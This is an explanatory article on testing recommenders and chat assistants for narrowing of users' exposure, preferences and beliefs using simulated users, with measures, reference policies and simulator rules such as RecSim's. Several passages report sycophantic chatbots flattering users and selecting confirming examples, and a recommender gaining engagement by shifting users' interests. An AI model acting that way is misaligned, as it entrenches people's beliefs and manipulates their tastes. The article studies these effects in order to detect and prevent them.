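# Testing AI systems for narrowing with simulated users whose preferences change

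## What narrowing is and why it is tested on simulated users

Narrowing is a loss of breadth in what a person sees, prefers or is willing to reconsider. One version is popularly called the "filter bubble". Narrowing is a concern with recommender systems, which pick songs, videos, products or news stories for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, and more recently with chat assistants built on language models. Many of these assistants now adapt their answers to what they have stored about the user. Developers can look for narrowing before release by running the system against simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people, respond to what the system shows them, and change as a result. If the simulated users narrow, developers can try to train the system not to cause it.

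### Three kinds of narrowing

Exposure means the items or answers a system shows, whether or not the user takes them up. It narrows when a music service fills a listener's front page with folk because she played one folk album last week. She may still like everything she liked before, but she no longer comes across it. A chat assistant can also narrow exposure. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that store their users' preferences, describes a parent who likes high-protein food and asks for fresh vegetable dishes for a child. The language model GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls, tofu stew, an omelette, a beef salad and edamame with shrimp, which reflected the parent's taste for protein even though the food was for the child.

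Preferences narrow when a person comes to want fewer kinds of things. A viewer might join a video service liking football, history and cooking, be shown mostly football for six months, and end up skipping history programmes even when they appear. With a chat assistant, a traveller who once praised a beach holiday might get beach suggestions every year and stop thinking of herself as someone who likes mountains. Both examples are plausible. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier research in which personalised systems shaped users' preferences instead of adapting to them, but it describes the evidence on personalised language models as scarce and partly limited to short periods.

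Belief updating narrows when a person becomes less likely to revise an opinion. Users often contribute to this through the way they search. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. Those who already thought caffeine was healthy tended to type searches that leaned towards its benefits, while sceptics' searches leaned towards its risks. Because search engines, like recommenders, rank items by relevance, each group got results that roughly matched the slant of its searches, and prior beliefs persisted more than when everyone used a balanced query. In the studies that asked about motives, few participants said they had been looking for confirmation. In one study, people rated a chatbot that gave several perspectives about as useful as one that kept closely to their question.

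Chat assistants also tend to agree with users and flatter them, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model were afterward more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than people who talked to a model that wasn't sycophantic.

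Homogenisation, in which different users come to see or choose the same things, is different from narrowing. For example, each shopper in a town might buy a wider range of goods than last year, even as they all come to buy the same range.

### The feedback loop

Narrowing can build on itself without anyone intending it, because the system learns from choices that it helped to produce. Suppose the service shows the folk listener ten albums, four of them folk, according to its policy, the rule that determines what it shows next. She chooses one, which may well be folk because four of the ten are. If it is, she gets to know the genre better and likes it slightly more. The developers then retrain the system on her choice, and the new policy gives folk six places out of ten. Both her preferences and the policy have therefore changed before the next round starts.

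Chat assistants can complete the feedback loop faster, because a stored note that the user "prefers short, practical advice" can replace the retraining step. *Tailored to you* explains that an assistant can tailor its answers to one person at the moment of use, even though the underlying model was never trained on that person's information.

The loop takes time to show its effects, and a comparison at a single moment can be misleading. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records and retraining the recommender every month. They varied how often the simulated users took an item from the recommender's list. Individual variety fell month by month in every run. Yet at the end, individual consumption was mostly more varied in the runs where users relied more on recommendations,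 clearly so for music and only mildly for shopping.

### Why logs and live experiments fall short

Large services' logs of what they showed and what users picked are a poor way to test a new policy for narrowing, because they were recorded under the old policy. A new policy would show different things, users would respond differently, and those responses would shape what it showed next. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, rule out fixed datasets for testing recommenders for this reason. They add that nobody observes a real user's preferences directly, only the user's choices.

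Those choices also have more than one possible explanation. A listener who plays folk every night may have loved it all along, may have learned to love it from the service, or may simply click on whatever is at the top of the page. Ekstrand (2021) writes in *Multiversal Simulacra* that the observations may be compatible with many different true states of the world. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, by Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, discusses a well-known study of political news on Facebook, which found that users' own choices mattered far more than the feed algorithm in keeping their reading ideologically aligned. Because the study captured only one moment, it could not show how far years of using the feed had formed those choices.

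Logs of past interactions are still useful. Carroll and colleagues train a model of users on them and then test new policies on that model. To do this, they have to assume something about how people choose, and they hope for data collected under many different policies.

Experiments on real people avoid some of these problems, but they have to run for a long time and they raise ethical concerns. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals shift over months of use, for reasons that include ageing and changes in personality, so an experiment would have to last long enough to separate the system's influence from ordinary life. Few experiments last that long. To find out whether a policy narrows people, the experimenter also has to expose some of them to it, which harms them if it does. A company can stop such an experiment, but it cannot restore the tastes people had at the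 start. Carroll and colleagues cite the cost and the risk of side effects as reasons not to gather training data by deploying an unsafe policy to users.

European Union law supplies a further reason to look early. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers very large online platforms and search engines, which means those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The list takes in:

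- illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of information and media pluralism;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

The full text from the Council of the European Union also requires providers to consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks, and Article 35 lists testing and adapting those systems as one possible remedy. Neither article mentions narrowing or requires simulated users. A provider would address narrowing under one of the listed risks, most naturally those to pluralism or civic discourse.

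These duties now extend, at least in part, to a chat assistant. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine and has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) note that the designation rests on the search function. They see a case for also treating ordinary chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess, but the question is open.

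Simulation is an alternative to logs and live experiments. In a closed-loop simulation, the system's outputs change the simulated users, and their responses feed back into the system. A developer can therefore run years of interaction in advance without harming anyone. However, any result is, as Lucherini and colleagues put it, "a statement about a model and not a real platform".

### Training penalties and the user who stays put

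Developers train many of these systems with rewards. The system produces an output, receives a score such as the time a user spent watching, and adjusts to score higher. A training penalty is an amount subtracted from that score when a measured harm occurs. Without a penalty, a system would lose no points for completely replacing its users' tastes, as long as they kept watching.

A penalty based on how much the user's preferences change from beginning to end would catch the football viewer but miss entrenchment. In entrenchment, a preference or belief stays the same because the system keeps confirming it.

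Suppose a music service is penalised according to how far a listener's preferences move from where they started. Folk makes up 90% of her plays, and on a more varied service it would fall to 60% after a year. The service under test keeps serving folk, so she stays at 90% and the penalty is zero. The more varied service, which would let her tastes broaden, would be penalised for the 30-point change. Carroll and colleagues warned that blindly penalising distance from initial preferences would produce a recommender that tries to keep them static.

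The same failure occurs with beliefs, for which there is data from real people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot her current hypothesis. The chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit it, and she mistakes them for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before. For example, if 100 people each give theory A a 60% chance and theory B a 40% chance, about 60 of them will mention A to the chatbot, hear only examples that fit A, and end up nearly certain of it. The other 40 will end up nearly certain of B. The average belief in A is still 60%, but all 100 people are now much harder to persuade.

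Measuring each person separately would catch that, but a penalty on change would still be flawed. Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "all even numbers". Over three rounds, each participant stated a guess, rated its likelihood from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from an AI. With the default version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. With even numbers drawn from a random list that ignored their guesses, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. A penalty on change in confidence would have been about ten times as large for the random list as for the chatbot, even though the random list helped people doubt a wrong guess. The task was a short, abstract game with little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to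 politics or health, but the flaw in the penalty does not depend on that size.

So the comparison has to be with what would have happened to the same person under another policy, called the reference policy. Nobody can observe that for a real user, who lives through only one history, but a simulator can run the same user under both policies.

### What the simulator's author decides

To produce them, the simulator needs a user model, the full set of assumptions that make up a simulated user. Its two essential parts are a choice model, which determines what the user picks from what the system shows, and a transition rule, which determines how preferences or beliefs change after each interaction. Someone has to write these, or choose the data and method for learning them. A folk-heavy feed will keep the listener on folk if the author assumes that people grow to like what they hear often, but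 the same feed will lead her to try jazz if the author assumes that repetition bores people.

The assumptions alone can produce narrowing. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual variety fell over time at every level of reliance on the recommender, including zero, where simulated users took nothing from its list. The recommender cannot have caused the fall at that level. It must come either from the measure itself or from the rule for how users choose on their own, which drew 40% of the options from each user's most frequent past choices and another 40% from what was popular with everyone. A developer who looked only at the runs with recommendations could easily have attributed the whole fall to the recommender.

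Expert opinion is also an unreliable guide to how people change. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people state an initial leaning on decisions drawn from a set of 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, and then let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic by their measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who consulted it ended up, on average, less far in the direction of their initial leaning than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. If a developer had written the majority view into a transition rule, the simulated users would have moved further toward their initial leanings, unlike the real users, and the developer might have penalised an assistant for a harm it was not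 causing. The experiment looked at single decisions, not months of use, so entrenchment over a longer period remains possible.

Ekstrand recommends changing the assumptions and running the simulation again. A finding that holds across a range of plausible assumptions deserves some trust, while one that reverses after a modest change should count as highly tentative. This is sound advice, but someone still has to decide which assumptions are plausible. Whoever chooses the assumptions about how people change also helps decide which systems count as harmful. The central question is whether a measurement that depends on those choices can justify a penalty that changes what real people see.

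## Choosing a measure of narrowing and a standard of comparison

Before running any simulated users, a developer has to choose a measure that should fall when people narrow, and another policy to compare against on that measure. Either choice can change the result. In a replication published in 2021, whether two common types of recommender made users more or less alike than they should be depended on a single line of code.

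### Variety in one person's feed

The usual measure of breadth in exposure is category entropy. To calculate it, sort the items on a user's list into categories, let p(c) be the share of items in category c, and compute

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over all categories. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A list of five items from five categories has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the most that a list of five can reach. Four folk albums and one jazz album come to 0.50, and five folk albums to 0. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compute this for each simulated shopper in each round and then average over shoppers.

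Entropy depends heavily on how the catalogue is divided into categories. Five folk albums have an entropy of 0 if the catalogue has one folk category, and 1.61 if it puts each album in its own category, such as bluegrass, sea shanties or Irish ballads. The office products in Yang and colleagues' data fall into 5 categories at the top level and 152 at the fourth, and they sensibly report entropy at several levels. Entropy also doesn't measure how different the categories are, so a feed split evenly between folk and country has the same entropy, 0.69, as one split evenly between folk and opera.

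Averaging can also hide how narrowing is distributed across users. If half the users have an entropy of 1.61 and the other half have 0, the mean is 0.80, the same as if every user's entropy had fallen from 1.61 to 0.80. A developer should therefore look at the spread across users. Entropy should also be measured over longer periods than one list, because a service that plays only folk on Monday and only jazz on Tuesday has zero entropy on both days, although the listener hears both genres over the week.

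More variety isn't always better for the user. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulated people choosing from 200 items without knowing in advance how much they would enjoy each one. Among users who got no recommendations and didn't mind risk, those with more varied histories tended to be worse off. Their histories were more varied because they had jumped to a distant part of the catalogue after disliking what they had just tried.

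Narrowing can also be measured inside some recommenders. Generative recommenders produce an item as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine. Yang and colleagues compute the entropy of the codes at each level and report the proportion lost between the first round and the last, (H₁ − H_T)/H₁. Code entropy can fall while category entropy holds steady, or the reverse. Measuring it helps show where a model is losing variety, but people see items, not codes, so on its own it is weak evidence of harm.

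### Measures across users

Jaccard overlap measures how similar two lists are. For lists A and B,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five with two items in common have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of users, it is a measure of homogenisation. It is a poor measure of narrowing, because two users who narrow into different niches, one into folk and the other into metal, have zero overlap.

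Jaccard overlap also counts only identical items. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), which introduces an open-source simulation toolkit, describes two viewers who are each loyal to a different creator. If the creators gradually start making similar videos, the viewers end up watching much the same thing, but their overlap stays at zero because they never watch the same video. In that setting, the paper instead measures the distance between the average item in each user's history.

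Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears on at least one user's list. An album that one person sees counts as much as an album that a million people see, so developers often add the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. If item i appears on sᵢ lists, there are n items, and the average number of appearances is m, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²m)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item appears equally often, and close to 1 when a single item accounts for nearly all appearances. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach track coverage and the Gini coefficient through repeated retraining of eight recommenders. They wanted to know whether niche films and new musicians keep getting an audience. Both measures suit that question, but neither describes what any individual sees.

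A toy service makes the difference clear. It has five users and 25 albums, five in each of five genres, and shows each user five albums.

| What the service shows | Entropy per user | Average Jaccard overlap | Coverage | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user gets all the albums from one genre, a different genre for each user | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone gets the same five albums, one from each genre | 1.61 | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
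| Each user gets one album from each genre, and no two users share an album | 1.61 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In the first row, every user is as narrow as possible, yet overlap, coverage and the Gini coefficient all have perfect scores. A developer who trained a system to optimize those three measures could end up with that service.

Combining individual and group measures into one score can hide the same problem. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place genres along a number line. They define inter-user diversity as the variance of users' average genres, and intra-user diversity as the variance of genres within each user's history, averaged over users. They measure the filter bubble by dividing inter-user diversity by intra-user diversity.

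Suppose one listener's albums sit at 0 and 2 on this line, and another's at 4 and 6. The listeners' averages are 1 and 5, so inter-user diversity is 4. Each listener's own variance is 1, so the ratio is also 4. If a recommender then moves both listeners to albums at 2 and 4, the ratio drops to 0, although neither has a wider range than before. Something like this happened in Anwar and colleagues' simulations, where recommenders based on past consumption weakened the filter bubble by pulling everyone towards the same blockbusters, with little effect on individual variety. Intra-user diversity on its own is therefore the right measure for a test of individual narrowing.

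### Breadth of preferences

In a simulation, the developer can read a user's preferences directly. If the user model stores them as a vector of weights over categories that add up to 1, the developer can use the weights in the entropy formula in place of the shares. A listener with a weight of 90% on folk and 10% on jazz has a preference entropy of 0.33 nats, and one at 60% and 40% has 0.67. This measure can detect that a viewer has stopped wanting history programmes even though the service still shows them.

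Preference entropy does not depend on which preferences the user holds. If the listener goes from 90% folk to 90% jazz, her entropy stays at 0.33, although the service may have replaced her tastes. Entropy also does not change when the service entrenches her at 90% folk.

Some researchers measure distance from the starting point instead. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a user's initial mix of genres, p₀, and the mix at a later time, pₜ:

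D = Σ p₀(c) ln(p₀(c) / pₜ(c))

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether a listener has narrowed or broadened. A listener who broadens from 90% folk to 60% has a divergence of 0.23, and one who narrows from 60% to 90% has 0.31.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) has a similar problem. Each simulated user has a positive or negative interest score for every item. The paper measures how far these scores have moved since the start, using the square root of the summed squared changes, and calls the user's interests degenerate if this distance grows without limit. A user who grew fonder of every item without limit would meet this definition, even though their interests had not narrowed.

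The measure also depends on whether the formula uses the simulated user's actual preferences or the system's record of them. Mansoury and colleagues computed divergence using the films in each user's profile on the system, and they point out that this measures change in the system's picture of the user, not in the user's actual tastes. Their simulated users had no changing tastes and picked films mainly by position on the list. Developers of a live service have only the profile, so it makes sense to compute divergence both ways in the simulation and see how closely the results agree.

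### How easily a user can leave a narrow feed

A feed may be narrow because the system confines the user or because the user likes it that way. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, try to separate these two causes by measuring what happens when users make an effort to broaden their feed. They call this measure bubble escape potential, or BEP.

They ran 200 simulated users against the same recommender twice. The users were language models with tastes drawn from real people's records. In one run, prompts told them to explore and to pick a few items outside their tastes. In the other, prompts told them to rely on the recommendations. Each run had eight rounds, with retraining between rounds. In every round Feng and colleagues counted the distinct categories recommended to each user, added up the counts, and divided the explorers' total by the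 passive users' total. BEP is the average of this ratio over the rounds:

BEP = (1/T) Σₜ [Σᵤ D(u,t) / Σᵤ D′(u,t)]

Here D(u,t) is the number of categories user u sees in round t when exploring, D′(u,t) is the number when passive, and T is the number of rounds. If explorers see six categories on average and passive users see five, BEP is 1.2. A lower value means that exploring increases variety less. On a set of film ratings, a random recommender had a BEP of 1.35, while TiCoSeRec, a much more accurate recommender that learns from the order of a user's choices, had 1.24.

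The figure for the random recommender is odd. Random lists don't respond to anything the user does, so effort should make no difference and the ratio should be close to 1. Feng and colleagues also set the explorers to the highest level of activity. The most likely explanation is that the explorers paged through more recommendations and so saw more categories. A developer who uses the measure should count categories over a fixed number of items.

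BEP also doesn't show how narrow the feeds are. It is 1.2 whether explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 10, or explorers see 2.4 and passive users see 2. Feng and colleagues regard this as a strength, because widening everyone's feed by the same proportion doesn't affect the result. But adding the same number of categories to everyone's feed lowers BEP. If explorers see six categories and passive users see four, BEP is 1.5. If both groups see one more category, it drops to 1.4, even though everyone's feed is wider.

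This could explain their most surprising result. When they replaced part of each list with random items, BEP fell slightly, to its lowest point at about 30% random items, and returned to its original level only at about 70%. They concluded that mild randomness doesn't help people escape filter bubbles. But the random items may also have helped the passive users most, which would lower the ratio while making their feeds broader, so a developer should look at the two category counts as well as the ratio.

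### Willingness to revise a belief

For beliefs, narrowing means moving too little in response to evidence, so the measure needs a standard for how far a person should have moved. Bayes' rule provides one. It is easiest to apply in log-odds, which for a credence p (the probability that a person gives to a claim) is ln(p / (1 − p)). The evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable it is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A Bayesian adds the logarithm of this ratio to her old log-odds. The measure is then

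R = (actual shift in log-odds) / (Bayesian shift in log-odds)

Suppose a user has a credence of 0.70 that a supplement works, which is 0.85 in log-odds. Her assistant shows her a trial whose result is three times as likely if the supplement doesn't work as if it does. The Bayesian shift is ln(1/3), or −1.10, which takes her log-odds to −0.25 and her credence to 0.44. If her credence falls only to 0.65, her log-odds are 0.62 and have shifted by −0.23. R is 0.21, so she has made 21% of the Bayesian shift.

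Log-odds are better than percentage points because the same evidence should move people by different numbers of points depending on where they start. The trial should lower a user at 0.70 by 26 points, but a user at 0.99 by only two, to 0.97. Measured in percentage points, the second user would look stubborn even if she responded perfectly.

R may be below 1 for reasons other than the assistant, such as people under-reacting to evidence generally or having good reasons to distrust the source. The developer therefore has to test the same simulated user with comparable evidence before and after months with the assistant, and again after the same period under a reference policy. Using evidence on both sides also helps, since a user might make 90% of the shift when a study supports her view and 21% when it doesn't.

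Whoever builds a simulation can set the likelihood ratio, but it is hard to determine for a real news article because people will disagree about how much more likely the article would be if the claim were false. R also covers only the evidence that reaches the user, and the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' proof misled even perfectly rational users through its choice of examples. So a developer also needs to record what evidence the assistant shows and how much of it goes against the user's current view.

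### What to compare the system with

These numbers mean little without a comparison. Suppose a listener's preference entropy is 0.33 nats after a year with the service under test, but would have been 0.67 nats under the reference policy. The difference, about a third of a nat, is the narrowing that the developer can attribute to the service, given the user model. Both runs should start from identical users and items, so that chance differences between them don't affect the comparison. Lucherini and colleagues did this for every recommender within each trial.

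A random recommender is the easiest reference to build, but using it means treating the catalogue's mix as normal. If 40% of the tracks on a music service are pop, then a feed with 40% pop counts as unbiased, whoever is listening. Almost any useful recommender will look narrow by comparison, because helping people find what they like means leaving out most of the catalogue. In Feng and colleagues' film test, a random list of 20 contained the film the user watched next about 0.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% for TiCoSeRec.

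Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard of comparison either. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest in an item changes slightly each time the service shows it, and these changes add up until interests become extreme. This happens even when the service picks items at random, though more slowly. A developer who treated the random run as harmless would miss any drift it shares with the system under test.

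An ideal recommender, sometimes called an oracle, recommends the items each user would value most, based on exact information about their preferences. This standard treats existing tastes as normal. If a user likes only folk, the ideal recommender gives her only folk, and a system that does the same counts as causing no narrowing. This is reasonable if tastes are fixed. If they change, "ideal" could refer to what the user liked at the start or to what she likes now, after months of the system's influence. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a recommender that always had accurate information about the user's current interests and served the top items was among the fastest at driving those interests to extremes. Whether such a recommender is a suitable standard therefore depends on the user model.

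A third option is to compare the new system with the one now in use. This treats the current system's behaviour as normal, including any narrowing it already causes. The comparison fits the decision a developer faces before a release, which is whether the new version is worse than the old one. The current system is also the only one of these references for which the company has records of behaviour with real users. But if each release may reduce variety by up to 2% compared with its predecessor, ten releases can reduce it by 18% without failing a test. Keeping one old version as a permanent reference prevents this.

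Researchers also use what people would choose without recommendations as a baseline. Aridor and colleagues do this, as do Barlacchi and colleagues, who describe their rule for unaided choice as a null model that is more realistic than following popularity alone and less arbitrary than choosing at random. Their runs without recommendations showed that the recommender was not the only cause of falling variety. For a chat assistant, the nearest equivalent is the same model with its memory of the user switched off.

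For a release decision, the two most useful comparisons are probably with a frozen earlier version and with a run without recommendations or memory. The first shows whether narrowing is getting worse, and the second shows whether it was already a problem. Random and ideal recommenders are still worth running to check that the simulator behaves sensibly. If the system looks fine against one reference and harmful against another, the developer should report both results.

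### How one line of code reversed a result

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) used the ideal recommender as their reference in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They studied what happens when a recommender learns from choices it has influenced. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item she hadn't tried, based on its place on her list of recommendations and her fairly accurate estimate of how much she would like it.

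They tested four working recommenders, along with random and ideal ones. The simplest recommended whatever was popular, and another used each user's social connections. Content filtering matched item attributes to the user's profile, and matrix factorisation inferred tastes from patterns in everyone's past choices. In the single-training condition, users saw random new items for 50 steps, after which the recommender trained once and ran for another 50. In the repeated-training condition, users saw random new items for 10 steps, and the recommender then ran for 90, retraining at every step.

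To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person most similar to them according to the recommender. They computed the Jaccard overlap between their histories and subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender. When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have been under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the excess kept growing. Users who became more like their partners also tended to get less value from what they chose.

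Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the study from its published description, without the original code. They kept the original 100 steps but ran 400 trials for each recommender in each condition instead of ten. Their curves didn't match the original ones exactly but showed the same main pattern. Homogenisation was much greater with repeated training than with single training, and the random recommender stayed close to the ideal one.

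*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the replication took months of trial and error. The team at first mistakenly paired users by their true preferences instead of the recommender's estimate of them, a difference of one line among hundreds. With this pairing, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more alike than the random one did. When the team paired users by estimated preferences, as in the original study, all the recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did.

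The likely reason is that the two rules pair different users. Two users with nearly the same true tastes get nearly the same items from an ideal recommender, so a recommender that misjudges one of them gives them less overlap than the ideal one would. Two users whom the system considers similar get nearly the same items from that system, whether or not their tastes match. An ideal recommender might give them much less overlap, which makes the system look homogenising. The original rule also forms new pairs whenever the system retrains, so the pairs being compared change from one step to the next.

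Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable. Pairing users by true preferences is better for comparing recommenders, since the pairs stay the same throughout the run and for every system. The original rule is better for finding out whether a system groups together people who are different. One of the original findings doesn't depend on this choice. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, all the non-random recommenders still made them more alike than the ideal one did. The popularity recommender had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The claim that retraining makes the whole population more alike is therefore better supported than the claim about similar users.

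### Four simulations that cannot be reconciled

Winecoff and colleagues also compared four well-known filter bubble simulations whose results seem to contradict one another. Two suggest that the recommender causes filter bubbles, and the other two suggest that users' own behaviour does.

| Simulation | What it measures | Compared with | What changes in the user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Overlap between the histories of paired users | Ideal recommender | Nothing | Repeated training makes users too alike |
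| Mansoury and colleagues | Divergence from the user's first profile, and between men's and women's profiles | Start of the run | Only the system's record | Profiles drift, and the two groups converge |
| Jiang and colleagues | Distance from the user's first interests | Other recommenders, including random | Interests | Interests run to extremes, and the recommender affects how fast |
| Aridor and colleagues | Distance between one user's successive choices, and overlap between users | No recommendations, and an oracle | Beliefs about items | Recommendations reduce individual narrowing but increase overlap |

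The user models may explain the disagreement, but the four studies can't establish this because they differ in almost everything else as well. Jiang and colleagues, like Aridor and colleagues, built tendencies towards narrowing into their simulated users and then traced narrowing to those users. The other two groups left such tendencies out and traced narrowing to the algorithm.

Separating the measures resolves part of the contradiction. Aridor and colleagues also computed the Jaccard overlap between users and, like Chaney and colleagues, found that recommendations increase it. Recommendations could therefore broaden what each person consumes while making people more alike.

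The remaining differences between the studies are harder to separate. In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, the recommender is given from the start how much people in general value each item and doesn't learn from anyone's choices, so it lacks the retraining loop that drives Chaney and colleagues' result. Jiang and colleagues simulate one user at a time, so overlap between users can't be computed. Mansoury and colleagues' users have no tastes that can change, so measuring the entropy of their true preferences would be pointless. The items also range from real films with genre labels to 200 points arranged in a circle.

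Winecoff and colleagues recommend that simulation researchers agree on a few core measures and include them in most studies, even when a study also needs a new one. To do this for these four, someone would have to run all the user models in one simulator, with the same items and recommenders, and compute every measure for each model. The four would still make different assumptions about whether a person's tastes change at all, and the choice of measure can't settle which assumption is right.

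## Writing rules for how a simulated user changes

A transition rule is often a single line of arithmetic that the simulator applies each time the user sees or picks something. After a folk album, some published rules raise the listener's interest in folk and others lower it.

### How RecSim works

RecSim is an open-source platform from Google for building simulated recommendation environments (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019). Each environment has parts that a developer can replace separately. One part creates the users and gives them hidden features, such as interests, and visible ones, such as demographics. A document model creates the items, each with a topic, a length and a quality. A choice model determines which item the user picks from the list, and a transition model, RecSim's name for the transition rule, then changes the user.

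One step of the simulation runs as follows:

1. The simulator looks up the user's current state and collects a set of candidate items from the document model.
2. It gives the recommender the candidates and the visible part of the user's state.
3. The recommender applies its policy and returns a list.
4. The simulator passes the list to the choice model, along with the user's full state, including her hidden interests.
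5. The choice model picks an item or nothing.
6. The simulator reports the choice to the transition model, which updates the user, and to the recommender, which can update its policy.

The recommender has to guess the user's interests from her choices, as a real service does. RecSim runs each user separately, so one user's choices can't affect another's tastes. It therefore can't simulate fashions or any narrowing that spreads through friends.

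RecSim's creators write that "we do not expect policies learned in simulation to be deployed in live systems". They built it to compare algorithms and expose their weaknesses under controlled conditions. Anyone who trains a recommender against simulated narrowing and then releases it is using the simulator in a way they did not intend.

RecSim's best-known environment comes from Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. They used it to test SlateQ, a method for choosing whole lists of items with their long-term effects in mind. There are 20 topics, and a new user's interest in each is a random number between −1 and 1. At each step the recommender picks three items out of ten candidates. The probability that the user chooses item j is

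P(j) = v(j) / Σ v(l)

where the sum runs over the items on the list and the option of choosing nothing. In a common version of this choice model, v is e raised to the power of the user's interest. Suppose a listener's interest is 0.5 in folk, 0 in jazz and −0.5 in metal, and choosing nothing counts as 0. If the list has one album of each kind, she picks folk 39% of the time, jazz 23%, metal 14%, and nothing 23%.

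Each user also has limited time, which runs down more slowly when she consumes high-quality items. Six topics have high average quality and 14 have low, so a recommender that plans ahead can keep users longer by moving their interests towards the better topics. The best version of SlateQ averaged an engagement score of 174.6 per session, compared with 166.3 for the best recommender that considered only the next choice and 159.2 for a random one. A recommender succeeds in this environment partly by changing what users want, so the rules for how users change matter.

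### The sign in RecSim's interest rule

When a user consumes an item, her interest I in its topic changes by a step whose size and direction depend on I. The SlateQ paper prints the step as

Δ = y(1 − |I|) × (−I)

with y set to 0.3. The simulator adds Δ to I with probability (1 + I)/2 and subtracts it with probability (1 − I)/2.

Ie and colleagues say this makes positive interests likely to become more positive and negative ones more negative, and that strong interests change less than neutral ones. The printed formula doesn't do that. If a listener's interest in folk is 0.5, Δ is 0.3 × 0.5 × (−0.5), or −0.075. A folk album lowers her interest to 0.425 three times out of four. An interest of 0, which should be the easiest to change, never changes.

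This is probably a misprint. *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020), which uses the same environment, has (1 − I) where the original has −I. With that change, the rule matches the explanation.

| Interest before | After one item, rule as printed | After one item, rule with (1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.425 (75%) or 0.575 (25%) | 0.575 (75%) or 0.425 (25%) |
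| 0 | 0 | 0.3 (50%) or −0.3 (50%) |
| −0.5 | −0.575 (75%) or −0.425 (25%) | −0.725 (75%) or −0.275 (25%) |

*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) gives the same probabilities and also describes the rule as strengthening the user's interest in what she clicks. But the RecSim paper repeats the printed formula. A developer who copied the formula from either paper would create listeners who slowly tire of folk, while following the explanation would create listeners who grow fonder of it. The same folk-heavy feed could then look harmless in one test and harmful in the other. Before any test for narrowing, it is worth taking a few minutes to put some values through the simulator's update rule and see which way they move.

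The corrected rule also makes a user's interest in a topic drift towards 1 or −1 if she keeps consuming it, regardless of which recommender supplied the items. Interests drift in much the same way in Jiang and colleagues' model.

### What T-RECS adds

T-RECS, the toolkit in which Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the study by Chaney and colleagues, keeps a user's actual preferences and item scores separate from those the recommender predicts. The recommender builds its lists from the predicted scores, and users choose according to their actual preferences. A developer can therefore tell a change in the user's preferences from a change in the system's predictions, the distinction that Mansoury and colleagues pointed out.

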